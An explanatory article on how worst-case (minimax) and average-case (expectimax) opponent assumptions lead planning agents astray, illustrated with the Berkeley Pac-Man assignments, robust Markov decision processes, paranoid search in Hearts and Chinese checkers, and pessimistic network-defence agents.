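# Misspecified opponent models: how assuming the worst case or the average case produces unintended behaviour in agents

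## How an agent's model of its opponent shapes its choices

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its opponent model is its assumption about how the other actors in its environment choose theirs. The "opponent" may be an enemy, as in chess, a partner, a passer-by or a chance process such as a roll of dice. An agent that plans ahead needs an opponent model because the result of its own move depends on what the others do next. If the model does not fit the real environment, it is misspecified, and the agent can do things that nobody wanted while pursuing exactly the goal its designer gave it.

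There are two standard assumptions about an agent's opponents. The worst-case assumption is that they always do what is worst for the agent. The average-case assumption is that they act according to a fixed probability distribution that does not depend on the agent's interests. Either assumption can be wrong. *ExpectiMax*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, uses "dangerous optimism" for assuming that the world is random when it is hostile, and "dangerous pessimism" for assuming the worst case when it is unlikely.

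### Goal, opponent model and decision rule

Charikar and Sadigh (2019) introduce the subject in *Lecture 9* of a Stanford course with a puzzle about three bins. Bin A holds the numbers −50 and 50, bin B holds 1 and 3, and bin C holds −5 and 15. A player picks a bin, then a second person picks one of its two numbers, which the player wants to be as high as possible. If the second person is on the player's side, the best bin is A, which gives 50. If the second person is hostile, the best is B, which gives at least 1. If the second person picks at random, the best is C, which averages 5, compared with 2 for B and 0 for A. The player's choice changes with their belief about the second person, even though the bins and the player's goal stay the same.

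A planning agent therefore has at least three parts that a designer can get right or wrong separately. The goal sets how much each outcome is worth, the opponent model describes what the others may do and how likely each move is, and the decision rule uses both to select an action. The puzzle shows that the model matters. The goal matters too, because a player who cares only about avoiding a negative number will take B even when the second person picks at random. The rule also matters, because a player who fully believes that the picks are random can still rank the bins by their lowest number instead of their average, and so also take B. Someone who sees a player choose B cannot tell whether the model, the goal or the rule led to that choice.

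### Minimax and expectimax

Programs extend this reasoning over many moves with a game tree. Each node is a state of the game, each branch is an action, and each path from the root to a final node is one way the game could go. The program assigns values to the final states first, then to the states one move earlier, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call this backward induction. The result is a policy, a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation.

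Write s for a state, s′ for the state that follows from an action, and d for the number of opponent moves that the program will still look ahead. Minimax, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is best, computes the value V(s, d) as follows:

- if the game is over at s, V(s, d) is the agent's payoff there;
- if d = 0, V(s, d) = Eval(s), an estimate of the state's value;
- if it is the agent's turn, V(s, d) = max V(s′, d), over the agent's actions;
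- if it is the opponent's turn, V(s, d) = min V(s′, d − 1), over the opponent's actions.

Expectimax chooses the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome. It changes only the last line. On the opponent's turn, it sets V(s, d) = Σ p(s′ | s) · V(s′, d − 1), where p(s′ | s) is the assumed probability that the opponent's move leads to s′.

Programs use the estimate Eval(s) because full game trees are too large to search. Chess offers about 35 legal moves per turn, and Charikar and Sadigh estimate that a game lasts about 50 moves for each side. A chess program therefore stops early and scores the position using features such as material, mobility and king safety. This adds a source of error unrelated to the opponent. *Adversarial Search* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) describes one form of it, the horizon effect, in which the program misses a drastic change because delaying moves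 push it beyond the depth limit.

With a complete search, minimax guarantees the agent at least the minimax value, whatever the opponent does. This follows from working backwards through the tree. On the opponent's turn, every move is worth at least as much to the agent as the worst one, and on its own turn the agent takes the branch with the highest value, so play cannot turn out worse than the computed value at any node. In the bins puzzle, the agent can secure at least 1 without knowing the opponent's motives or habits.

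The minimax guarantee holds only if the game tree contains everything that can happen. Charikar and Sadigh also give a version of the puzzle in which a coin toss follows the player's choice, and heads shifts that choice one bin to the left, with A wrapping round to C. A hostile opponent then picks the number. Bin B now averages −24.5, because half the time the player lands in A and receives −50, and the best choice is C at −2. A minimax player who had left the coin out of the tree would still pick B, expect at least 1, and lose 24.5 on average. The guarantee also fails when an evaluation function, Eval, replaces the true payoffs, because it gives only estimates (University of Washington, *CSEP 573 Lecture Notes 3*, 2025).

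Expectimax instead guarantees the highest possible expected payoff against an opponent who acts with the assumed probabilities. A single game can still go badly, and the guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities are wrong. In the original puzzle, the expectimax player chooses C, which yields 5 on average against an opponent who picks at random and −5 against a hostile one.

Minimax is the special case of expectimax in which the opponent's worst move for the agent has probability 1 and every other move has probability 0. The worst-case assumption is therefore an opponent model too, and a very confident one. Expectimax does not require the agent to assume a harmless opponent. In one exercise in the *ExpectiMax* slides, the opponent follows a short minimax search 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random. If that opponent has two moves, the one its search recommends has probability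 0.9 (0.8 plus half of the remaining 0.2) and the other has 0.1. Expectimax with these probabilities is the correct method, but it takes a lot of computation because the agent has to simulate its opponent at every node to find them. The same slides caution that holding a probabilistic belief about another agent does not imply that the other agent is choosing at random, since the probabilities may simply express what the first agent does not know.

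### A worked example

A game tree with four endings is enough to calculate how much payoff each mistake loses. The agent chooses between two actions, Safe and Risky, and the opponent then chooses how the game ends. Safe leads to a payoff of 3 or 4, and Risky leads to 0 or 12.

Minimax compares the worst endings, 3 and 0, and picks Safe. Expectimax with even odds compares the averages, (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 and (0 + 12) / 2 = 6, and picks Risky. Both calculations are correct. What each choice then earns depends on who is actually sitting across the board:

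| Real opponent | Payoff of Safe | Payoff of Risky | Loss from choosing Safe | Loss from choosing Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Random, even odds | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Friendly | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that assumes chance and meets an enemy loses 3 points, and an agent that assumes an enemy and meets chance loses 2.5 on average. These losses are close only because of the particular payoffs. In the bins puzzle, an agent that assumes chance against an enemy loses 6 points (−5 where 1 was available), and one that makes the reverse error loses 3 (2 where 5 was available). The largest loss in the table comes from treating a friend as an enemy. That agent scores 4, more than the 3 it counted on, so it cannot tell from its score that 12 was available.

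An opponent can fall anywhere between random and fully hostile. Let p be the probability that the opponent picks the worse ending. Safe is then worth 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, and Risky is worth 12(1 − p) = 12 − 12p. Risky is better when 12 − 12p > 4 − p, which means p must be below 8/11, or about 0.73. An expectimax agent facing the mostly hostile opponent of the exercise, with p = 0.9, values Safe at 3.1 and Risky at 1.2, so it chooses Safe, as minimax does.

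The difference between the two actions' expected scores, 8 − 11p, also shows when a wrong belief does no harm. If an agent believes p is 0.5 but the true value is 0.7, it expects 6 points from Risky and will average only 3.6. Risky is still the better choice, because Safe would average 3.3. If the true value is 0.8, the same belief leads the agent to choose the wrong action, and it loses an average of 0.8 points. Even a large error in the opponent model changes the agent's behaviour only if it moves the agent's belief across the threshold where the better action changes.

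### Misspecification, regret and unintended behaviour

An agent's single model is misspecified if it does not describe the real environment. For an agent that learns, the term has a narrower meaning: its set of candidate models leaves out the true one, which can happen before it has seen any data. This meaning goes back to how statisticians set up their problems. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) assumes that the true probability distribution is unknown but belongs to a given class. In one of its examples, an inspector samples a batch of manufactured goods without knowing the share of defective units. The inspector knows that the draws are random, so each possible share corresponds to one distribution in the class, and the inspector can use data to learn which is correct. If a dishonest supplier steered the inspector towards sound units, no share of defects would describe the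 draws correctly, and the true distribution would lie outside the class.

Decision theorists call the losses in the table regret, which is the best payoff available in a given environment minus the payoff the agent obtained there. The regret of action a in environment e is max U(a′, e) − U(a, e), where U is the payoff and the maximum is taken over all the agent's actions a′. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe converting a payoff table into a regret table by finding the best payoff in each column, which represents one state of the world, and subtracting every payoff in that column from it. The statistician Leonard Savage based a decision rule, minimax regret, on this quantity, but here it is used only as a measure.

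When the opponent is random, the environment is the coin, not the result of a single toss. An agent that picks Risky against even odds and gets 0 has been unlucky, but its regret is zero because no other action had a higher average payoff.

Unintended behaviour is any behaviour that the designer did not want. It is easy to confuse with regret, which compares the agent's result with the best result, judged by the agent's own goal. An agent with a perfect opponent model but a badly chosen goal can have zero regret and still do something its designer strongly objects to. When the designer and the agent share the right goal, a false opponent model leads to regret by the designer's standard too. Pac-Man programs that differ only in how they expect the ghosts to move are a simple example of this second case.

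### Where the two assumptions come from

The worst-case assumption comes from game theory, whose foundations von Neumann laid in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). The central theorem concerns two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. As Karlin and Peres state it in *Game Theory, Alive* (2015), every such game has a value, an amount that one player can secure on average and to which the other can limit the average loss, even when each knows the other's strategy. In these games, the worst-case assumption is close to an accurate description of the opponent, who gains from whatever hurts the agent.

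Wald applied minimax to problems that contain no opponent. In his theory an experimenter plays against Nature, which "chooses" the true distribution, and the minimax solution is the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, Wald dated his recognition of the link with game theory to a 1945 paper, and scholars have disagreed about how far his earlier work depended on von Neumann. Wald admitted that one can hardly attribute to Nature a wish to do harm, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to act as if it had such a wish. This distinction matters when judging a pessimistic agent, because one designer may use minimax because she believes in an enemy, while another may use it as insurance without believing in one. Against a coin, both agents will pick Safe and give up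 2.5 points, but the first designer was wrong about the world, whereas the second accepted the loss in return for protection against the worst case.

The average-case assumption is older. In *Essay on probabilities*, Laplace reduced the theory of chance to counting "equally possible" cases, meaning cases we are equally undecided about. The even odds in the Safe and Risky example are of this kind, and they can express either ignorance or knowledge that a coin is fair. When the cases are not equally possible, we must first find their probabilities, which Laplace counted among "the most delicate points" of the theory. Bayesian decision theory generalises the method by having the agent assign a probability to each possible state of the world, called a prior, and take the action with the best average result. Wald objected on practical grounds that in many problems there is no reason to assume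 a prior exists, and that when one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it.

Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best average-case solution for one particular prior, the least favourable. In the Safe and Risky tree, that prior puts all its weight on p = 1, where even the better action earns only 3 points. By then the choice among such rules had become a subject in itself, and Milnor (1951) compared several in *Games Against Nature* by the axioms they satisfy.

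## Pac-Man: one goal, two assumptions, two behaviours

The introductory artificial intelligence course at the University of California, Berkeley, teaches minimax and expectimax with a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, and several other universities use its assignments. Pac-Man moves through a maze and has to eat every food pellet without touching a ghost. Students write two programs that choose Pac-Man's moves to maximize the score. The minimax program assumes that every ghost will make the move that is worst for Pac-Man, while the expectimax program assumes that every ghost picks at random among its legal moves. Because minimax is a special case of expectimax, if the two programs search equally far ahead from the same position and rank different moves highest, the difference comes from what they assume about the ghosts.

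### Rules and scoring

In the course code (*pacman.py*), DeNero and Klein subtract 1 point for each move Pac-Man makes, including standing still. Each pellet adds 10 points. Eating the last one adds another 500 and wins the game, while touching a ghost subtracts 500 and ends it. Capsules let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each, but the calculations for the two small mazes below do not involve capsules.

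The code also restricts how the ghosts move. A ghost cannot stand still, and it can turn back only at a dead end. It therefore has three legal moves at a four-way crossing and one in a straight corridor. When a ghost has only one legal move, the worst-case and random assumptions give the same prediction, so the two programs can behave differently only if some ghost will have a choice.

Pac-Man moves first in each round, then each ghost moves in turn. The course measures search depth in rounds, so a search of depth 3 with two ghosts covers three moves by Pac-Man and six by the ghosts. At the depth limit, the programs use the current score to estimate how good the position is, unless a student writes a better estimate.

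### The trapped Pac-Man

The trappedClassic maze is eight cells by five, including walls, and has two ghosts and four pellets. Pac-Man starts in a narrow corridor with a ghost nearby to the east. The pellets are in another corridor, and to reach them Pac-Man has to go west, get past the second ghost and turn south.

The minimax Pac-Man, searching to depth 3, runs straight into the nearest ghost. UC Berkeley's *Project 2* (2025) explains that a Pac-Man that believes its death is unavoidable will end the game as soon as possible "because of the constant penalty for living". The expectimax Pac-Man, in the same position and at the same depth, tries to escape. Yuke Zhu's *Uncertainty and Utilities*, a set of University of Texas slides based on the Berkeley lectures, captions the two demonstrations "End your misery!" and "Hold on to hope, Pacman!"

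The assignment does not list minimax's final score, but the scoring rules imply −501, since Pac-Man loses 1 point for his single move and 500 for dying. Doyeol Oh's *CS470 Coding Assignment 2* reports that score in all 100 games at depth 3 and another 100 at depth 4, with every game ending after one move. An AI assistant drafted the code and text of this undated student report, but the code passed the course's automatic tests and the measured score matches the rules.

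According to Stanford's *Pac-Man, now with ghosts*, students should see expectimax win about half the time, with a score of 532 or 531, and otherwise finish at −502. Four pellets and a win are worth 540 points and each move loses one, so the wins take eight or nine moves. A score of −502 fits a death on the second move with nothing eaten, so the gamble is decided almost at once. Either the second ghost meets Pac-Man in the corridor, or it goes the other way and leaves the route to the food open. If that ghost has two directions to choose from, we would expect Pac-Man to win about half the time.

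The minimax program evaluates the same two options. If Pac-Man goes east, it dies on the first move, for a score of −501. The program assumes that if Pac-Man goes west, the second ghost will turn towards it, so Pac-Man will die on the second move, for −502. The program chooses east because that score is higher. This is correct given its assumption, since a player who is certain to die and loses a point per move should die quickly.

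The expectimax program does not find the winning line either, because a win takes at least eight moves and the search stops after three. It values the move west at roughly −250, the average of a death at −502 and a position in which Pac-Man is still alive after three moves, which scores about −3 if it has eaten nothing. This estimate is far below what the move is really worth but far above −501, so the program still makes the right choice. Searching further would improve the estimate but would not help minimax, which assumes the ghost always closes the trap and so finds no win at any depth.

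### What one point decides

Against random ghosts, trying to escape scores ½ × 532 + ½ × (−502) = 15 points on average, while dying at once scores −501. The false worst-case assumption therefore lowers Pac-Man's average score by about 516 points per game. Pac-Man chooses to die at once because minimax gives no weight to the chance of scoring 532, and −501 is one point better than −502.

Let q be the probability that the ghost catches Pac-Man if Pac-Man tries to escape. Escaping then has an expected score of 532(1 − q) − 502q = 532 − 1034q. Rushing the ghost scores −501, so it is the better choice only if q is above 1033/1034, or about 99.9%. The minimax program assumes that capture is certain, but the true probability is about 50%.

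The penalty per move makes a quick death score better than a slow one, but removing it would not reliably make the minimax Pac-Man try to escape. Every death with no food eaten would then score −500, and a win would score 540. Minimax would value both directions at −500, so its choice would depend on how the program breaks ties, for example by taking the first move on its list. Expectimax would value a full escape attempt at ½ × 540 − ½ × 500 = 20 points and would still go west.

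The penalty per move is also far too small to justify the rush on its own. If each move lost Pac-Man c points, a win in eight moves would score 540 − 8c, a death on the second move −500 − 2c and a death on the first −500 − c. If Pac-Man were equally likely to win in eight moves or be caught on the second, dying on the first move would be the better choice only when c was above 130. The actual penalty is 1, and it is there to stop Pac-Man from dawdling. The rush requires both the penalty and the false belief about the ghosts, so correcting the belief is enough to remove it without changing the designer's scoring.

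### Looking further ahead can make play worse

I also ran minimax in trappedClassic with shallower searches. At depths 1 and 2, Pac-Man won 50 of 100 games, with average scores of 14 and 15. At depths 3 and 4, it won none. The depth-2 average equals the 15 points calculated above for expectimax, so the false assumption did no measurable harm at that depth.

The assumption about the ghosts was equally wrong at every search depth, but it affected the program's choice only from depth 3 onwards. A search of one or two rounds ends before the trap closes, so the program finds a sequence of moves that keeps Pac-Man alive and follows it. Within three rounds, two perfectly hostile ghosts can catch Pac-Man whatever it does, so a search of that depth or more compares only sequences that end in its death. A designer who had tested this Pac-Man at depth 2 would have found nothing wrong with it, and might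 reasonably have expected a deeper search to play better.

A smaller example in the same report shows the reversal in numbers. Pac-Man stands in the middle of a five-cell corridor with a ghost at each end. At depth 1, moving towards either ghost scores −501 and standing still scores −1, so Pac-Man stands still. At depth 2, standing still scores −502 because it leads to death one round later, so Pac-Man runs into a ghost for −501.

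The example makes the arithmetic easy to follow but does not contain the error. Under the course's rules, both ghosts in that corridor have only one legal move at each step, so even random ghosts would close in on Pac-Man, and he loses nothing by rushing them. In trappedClassic, a ghost has a choice, and a minimax Pac-Man runs at a ghost there too.

Worst-case assumptions also accumulate as the search gets deeper. Suppose a ghost has three legal moves at each turn and blocks Pac-Man's way to some food only if it moves in one specific direction twice in a row. A random ghost will do this with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, but minimax plans as if it were certain. If blocking takes four such moves in a row, the true probability falls to about 1%, but minimax still treats it as certain.

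### A hopeless forecast and a frequent win

In the maze minimaxClassic, the worst-case assumption is just as false, yet Pac-Man often wins. The maze is nine cells by five, with three ghosts and two pellets. According to Stanford, minimax gives the starting position a value of 9, 8, 7 and −492 at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three values are the scores for eating one pellet and surviving until the search ends (10 − 1, 10 − 2 and 10 − 3). At depth 4, hostile ghosts can always catch Pac-Man, and −492 is the score for eating one pellet, making two moves and dying (10 − 2 − 500).

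Stanford reports that the depth-4 Pac-Man wins 50 to 70% of its games against random ghosts. UC Berkeley reports 665 wins in 1,000 games, enough to estimate the true rate to within about three percentage points, and Oh counted 63 wins in 100. A win in four moves scores 516, about a thousand points above the value the search returned.

A minimax value is the result against the most damaging opponent, not a forecast for an ordinary one, so there is no contradiction here. Pac-Man treats its death as certain in both layouts, yet it plays well here and badly in trappedClassic. Oh attributes the difference to the position of the food. Here, the first pellet lies one step west of the start, and the shortest route to both pellets takes four moves. Under the worst-case assumption, the best available outcome is to die after eating a pellet, so Pac-Man goes for the food, which is also how the winning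 route begins. In trappedClassic, the best available death lies in the opposite direction from the food.

The win rate in minimaxClassic also depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Oh tested different orders using alpha-beta pruning, a method that skips branches which cannot change the minimax value. At depth 4, Pac-Man won 54 of 100 games when the program examined the most promising-looking moves first, and 25 of 100 when it examined the least promising first. Oh attributes the gap to ties, which the program settles by taking the first of the equally valued moves. If so, minimax gave equal values to moves that led to very different win rates against the ghosts actually in the maze.

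None of these sources gives a score for expectimax at depth 4 in minimaxClassic, so we do not know how much the false assumption lowers the score there. A win rate of 66% shows only that the reduction can be much smaller than the forecast of −492 suggests.

### When the evaluation function is to blame

On larger boards, minimax Pac-Man behaves oddly in a milder way. UC Berkeley warns students that it will be good at not dying but bad at winning, and that it may thrash around right next to a dot without eating it. Part of this behaviour arises because the program judges positions by the current score alone, not because it is too afraid of ghosts. With a search of depth 2, eating a pellet now and then moving on gives 10 − 2 = 8 points, and waiting one move before eating it also gives 8. Because the two options tie, the program may wait, and on its next turn it faces the same tie again.

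Oh separated the effect of the evaluation function from that of the opponent model in a maze called smallClassic, with 55 pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Minimax at depth 2 won 17 of 100 games when it judged positions by the score. Oh then used an evaluation function that also rewards being near food and penalises being next to a ghost, but kept the false assumption that the ghosts choose the worst moves for Pac-Man. Wins rose to 89 of 100, and at depth 1 the same change raised them from 3 to 76. Most of the failure on that board therefore came from the evaluation function.

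The same replacement did not help minimax in the cramped minimaxClassic layout. At depth 1 its wins fell from 56 to 26 out of 100, and at depth 2 they rose from 39 to 44, a difference that chance could easily explain. Oh argues that the worst-case assumption makes the new penalty too strong there, because a ghost could step next to Pac-Man after almost any useful move. That is plausible, but Oh did not test it directly by running expectimax with the same evaluation function.

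### Both programs against both kinds of ghost

To compare "dangerous optimism" with "dangerous pessimism", the Berkeley lecturers ran each Pac-Man against each kind of ghost, with five games per pairing. Zhu gives the results below, and the University of Washington slides have the same figures:

| Pac-Man program | Against an adversarial ghost | Against a random ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 5 wins, average score 483 | 5 wins, average score 493 |
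| Expectimax | 1 win, average score −303 | 5 wins, average score 503 |

Each program scored higher than the other against the ghost it assumes. Against the random ghost, minimax's false assumption lowered its score by 503 − 493 = 10 points. Both programs won all five games there, so they ate the same food, and the simplest explanation for the gap is that the cautious minimax Pac-Man took about ten more moves per game. Against the adversarial ghost, expectimax's false assumption lowered its score by 483 − (−303) = 786 points, because Pac-Man died in four of five games.

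Each average comes from only five games, so the 786-point gap against the adversarial ghost is imprecise. A win is worth about a thousand points more than a loss, so one more win would have raised the average of −303 by about 200, and the gap could easily have been 600 or 1,000. The evidence for which program did better against this ghost is stronger. If both had been equally good, then given six wins in ten games, the probability of a five-to-one split in either direction would have been 10/210, or about 5%. The ten-point gap against the random ghost is harder to judge, because the slides don't include the spread of the scores.

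The results also depend on how the lecturers built the players. Pac-Man searched to depth 4 with a hand-written evaluation function that steered it away from trouble. The adversarial ghost searched only to depth 2, with a different function that steered it towards Pac-Man. Even minimax's model of this ghost was only approximately right, because a ghost that chases Pac-Man does not always make the move that most reduces Pac-Man's value. The model was still close enough for Pac-Man to win all five games. A different evaluation function might have changed any of the four cells, as the results in smallClassic suggest.

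In the trappedClassic maze, falsely assuming the worst case lowers Pac-Man's score by about 516 points, while falsely assuming the average case would lower it by one. If the ghosts really were hostile, the expectimax Pac-Man would try to escape, meet the second ghost and end at −502, where minimax would get −501. The lecture's table shows the opposite pattern, and from it alone a designer could conclude that pessimism is a safeguard that loses few points when it is wrong.

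| Maze | Cost of assuming the worst against random ghosts | Cost of assuming random moves against hostile ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture's maze | 10 | 786 |
| trappedClassic | about 516 | 1 |

Which error is worse depends on the maze. In the lecture's maze, Pac-Man can stay out of a hostile ghost's reach and still eat all the food, so it loses a little time if it is too cautious but dies if it is too trusting. In trappedClassic, no move is safe against hostile ghosts, so caution can save at most one point, and it makes Pac-Man give up an even chance of winning.

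## Assuming the worst when it is not true

A minimax agent judges each action only by its worst outcome. It loses nothing by this against a hostile opponent, but when the opponent is indifferent or friendly, the agent ignores most of the information it needs.

### What the worst outcome leaves out

An agent that expects every action to end equally badly will choose whichever avoids a trivial loss, as the trapped Pac-Man did over a single point. Similarly, a job applicant who is certain that every employer will reject her stays at home to save the hour an application takes.

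An agent that does not see its position as lost can still pass up large gains by assuming the worst. In the Safe and Risky tree, minimax would still pick Safe if Risky's good ending rose from 12 to 12,000 points. Against an opponent who picks at random, the agent would then give up almost 6,000 points on average to be sure of getting 3.

Worst-case agents also overpay for protection. Suppose a shopkeeper can pay c for a guard who would prevent a robbery, and the robbery would lose her L. If she assumes that the robbery will happen, she hires the guard whenever c is less than L. But if its true probability is p, the guard saves her only pL on average. With L at $10,000 and p at 1%, she would pay up to $10,000 to save an average of $100. Hiring the guard does cap her loss at c. A shopkeeper whom one robbery would bankrupt might sensibly pay well over $100 for that, just as people buy house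 insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

An agent that wrongly assumes the worst can also harm the people it mistakes for enemies. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a guard at a checkpoint who does not know whether an approaching stranger is neutral or hostile. The guard can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare, and the scoring penalises actions that could endanger a neutral person. Some of the simulated adversaries imitate neutral behaviour to get through. The worst-case assumption is especially harsh here because a guard who held it would treat even a calm approach as deception, and a neutral stranger would have no way to prove otherwise. Shen and How's guard instead keeps updating an estimate of the probability that the stranger is hostile.

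### How pessimism grows over many steps

A designer can also assume the worst within limits. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under chance, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a range of candidates, and the agent plans for the worst candidate in the range. The value of a state s is

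V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)) ]

Here U(s, a) is the uncertainty set, which contains every transition model P that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. r is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula reduces to ordinary average-case planning if the set holds only one model, and to minimax if it holds every conceivable transition. Shen and How describe a version for agents that cannot see the whole state, in which the observation probabilities are also uncertain.

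A modest uncertainty set can still produce extreme caution, because the agent applies the worst model again at every step. For example, a warehouse robot must cross twenty squares to make a delivery worth 100 points, with a small risk on each square of a crash that ends the trip. The robot succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the risk is 1% per square, and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if it is 10%. A designer who is unsure of the risk might put everything from 1% to 10% in the uncertainty set. Planning for the worst case, the robot will then value the trip at about 12 points, so it will hand the parcel to a member of staff if that earns 30 points. If the true risk is 1%, this choice loses about 52 points on average.

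On a single square, the pessimistic risk figure lowers the robot's expected chance of survival only slightly, from 99% to 90%. The robot would still accept any route of up to 11 squares, as a well-informed robot would. It refuses routes of 12 squares or more, although at the true risk of 1% per square, even a route of 119 squares would be worth more than 30 points. Tests on routes of 11 squares or fewer would therefore not reveal the problem.

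Real risks compound in the same way, and this is the strongest reason to accept some overcaution. Suppose an agent can earn 2 points per round by acting boldly or 1 point by acting cautiously, but acting boldly carries a small chance of a disaster that ends the game. Over a single round, boldness is better if the chance of disaster is below 50%. Over 1,000 rounds, caution is better once that chance exceeds about 0.16% per round, because a disaster also destroys everything the agent would have earned afterwards. An average-case agent that knew the risk was above this level would choose caution too. But few designers can estimate a risk that small, and a worst-case agent doesn't need the estimate. If caution is the wrong choice, the agent loses at most half the available points.

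The formula can also make an agent more cautious than its designer intended. It takes the minimum separately for each state, so the imagined adversary can pick a different model from the set at every step and combine harms that could never occur together. Suppose a drone has to fly ten kilometres east and return on a battery that holds 100 units of charge. The wind will blow from the east all day or from the west all day. A leg against the wind uses 60 units and a leg with the wind uses 30, so the round trip takes 90 units either way. A robust planner that picks the worst wind separately for each leg assumes a headwind in both directions, calculates that the trip needs 120 units and keeps the drone on the ground.

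Planners accept this distortion because it makes the calculation manageable. If the worst model for each state can be found separately, a property researchers call rectangularity, the program can work backwards from the end as it does in a game tree. Linking the steps would mean evaluating whole plans against each possible wind, which is easy with two winds but can become intractable when many uncertain quantities depend on one another. Choosing the worst model separately for each state is accurate when the opponent can change its behaviour at each step, as a human enemy can, but wrong when one fixed, unknown fact governs the whole episode.

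### When every other player counts as an enemy

A similar error is easy to make in games with three or more players, where each opponent usually wants to win for itself rather than to hurt the agent in particular. The direct extension of minimax to such games, maxⁿ, assumes that each player maximises its own score. In *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (2000), Nathan Sturtevant and Richard Korf discussed a simpler rule, which they named "paranoid". It assumes that all the other players are allied against the agent, which reduces the game to two sides.

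Sturtevant (2003), in *Multi-Player Games*, uses hands from Hearts to show where the paranoid rule goes wrong. Players in Hearts try to avoid points. Each heart taken counts 1 point and the queen of spades counts 13. In one three-player hand, the first player leads the nine of spades, and the second player, a program using the paranoid rule, holds the queen and the six. If it plays the six, the natural choice, the third player has to take the trick with the jack and ordinarily ends up with all 17 points. But the program assumes that the first player will deliberately take points to rescue the third and force the queen on the second. It therefore predicts that it will take 13 points whichever card it plays, so the two cards tie. If it breaks the tie the wrong way, it plays the queen at once and takes 13 points that it would probably have avoided by playing the six.

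In another of Sturtevant's hands, a player can lead the queen of spades with a good chance of taking no points. She would take 6 only if the next player chose to win the queen, taking 13 points himself, so that he could pass the lead back to her. According to Sturtevant, most people would run that risk rather than accept a certain 5 points, but a player following the paranoid rule always takes the 5. That choice gives her fewer expected points only if the probability of the next player's sacrifice is above 5/6, or 83%.

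Sturtevant still finds uses for the paranoid rule. A player who needs to take fewer than 10 points to win can use it to look for a line of play that guarantees this, whatever the others do. Maxⁿ offers no such guarantee unless its model of the opponents is perfect, including how they break ties between equally good moves. The paranoid rule also lets the program skip much more of the tree. With three players, ten available moves per turn and a search six turns deep, maxⁿ without any shortcuts examines about a million final positions, while paranoid search needs to examine roughly 10,000 in the best case.

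Paranoid search assumes that all opponents are allied against the player. This is often unrealistic, but the extra depth it allows can outweigh the error. In three-player Chinese checkers, Sturtevant's paranoid program won 60.6% of its games against maxⁿ. Schadd and Winands repeated the experiment over 600 games in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* and got 58.3%. The advantage was smaller in the card game Hearts, and the two rules were evenly matched in Spades. These results compare whole programs with equal computing time, so they do not show that the opponents behaved like an alliance. Paranoid search looked an average of 4.9 turns ahead in Schadd and Winands's Chinese checkers tests with a quarter of a second per move, compared with 3.0 for maxⁿ.

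Schadd and Winands then tried best-reply search, a less pessimistic method that searches about as deep. Only the opponent with the most damaging reply moves after the agent, and the others pass. The table gives best-reply search's share of wins against paranoid search in three-player games, where equally strong programs would each get 50%. Focus is a game of stacking and capturing pieces, and Rolit is a version of Othello for several players.

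| Game | 0.25 seconds per move | 1 second | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese checkers | 71.2% | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Focus | 58.0% | 68.2% | 67.2% |
| Rolit | 29.3% | 57.9% | 49.5% |

The less pessimistic program usually won, but pessimism was not the only difference between the two. Opponents pass in best-reply search, so it covers more of the agent's own future moves. With six players and five seconds per move, both programs search about five turns ahead, which includes three of the agent's own moves in best-reply search but only one in paranoid search.

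The effect of pessimism is easier to see in Rolit. On a small board with three players, neither the first nor the second player can gain a point if the other two gang up on them, so a paranoid program in either position that searched to the end would rate all its moves equally. Schadd and Winands suggest that paranoid search did well at the shortest time setting because it had not yet looked far enough ahead to become too cautious. Minimax Pac-Man got worse with depth in the same way. The result at five seconds fits this explanation less well, since paranoid search recovered to an even score. Schadd and Winands think best-reply search was by then weakened by a flaw of its own, because positions in which players have passed illegally become misleading when every move changes much of the board.

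### Defending a network against the strongest attacker

Most security alerts do not mean an attack, although break-in attempts are common enough that engineers have good reason to consider the worst case. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) write μ for the probability that an attacker is present, p for the probability that the attacker's activity sets off an alert, and q for the probability of a false alert. The probability of an alert is then (1 − μ)q + μ(p + q − pq). If μ is 5%, p is 50% and q is 10%, the probability of an alert is 12.25%, and an attacker is present for only 22% of alerts. A defender that always assumes an attacker is present will also respond to the other 78%, which uses resources without any benefit.

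In their experiment, the researchers always included an attacker and varied how much information it had. The attacker tried to spread ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment, to more than 80% of the 50 computers in a simulated network. The defender could scan for infections, make a computer harder to attack, or restore it to a clean state. It won by removing the attacker or keeping it from reaching its target until the simulation ended. Both sides were reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

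Galinkin and colleagues trained two defenders. One trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours. The other, the pessimistic one, trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. After 3,000 practice games, each defender played 500 test games in each setting. They also tested both against a scripted attacker that neither had trained against.

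The pessimistic defender did worse on average. It fell behind during training, never recovered, and learned to limit its losses instead of looking for a way to remove the attacker. Training it for up to 10,000 games made its test results even worse. It also reacted more drastically. Restoring a computer, the action with the largest penalty in the simulator, made up 41.85% of its moves, against 33.4% for the other defender. This and the other differences in their moves raise the average penalty per move by about 8%. Galinkin and colleagues present the rewards as charts and don't give a single figure for how much pessimism lowered them.

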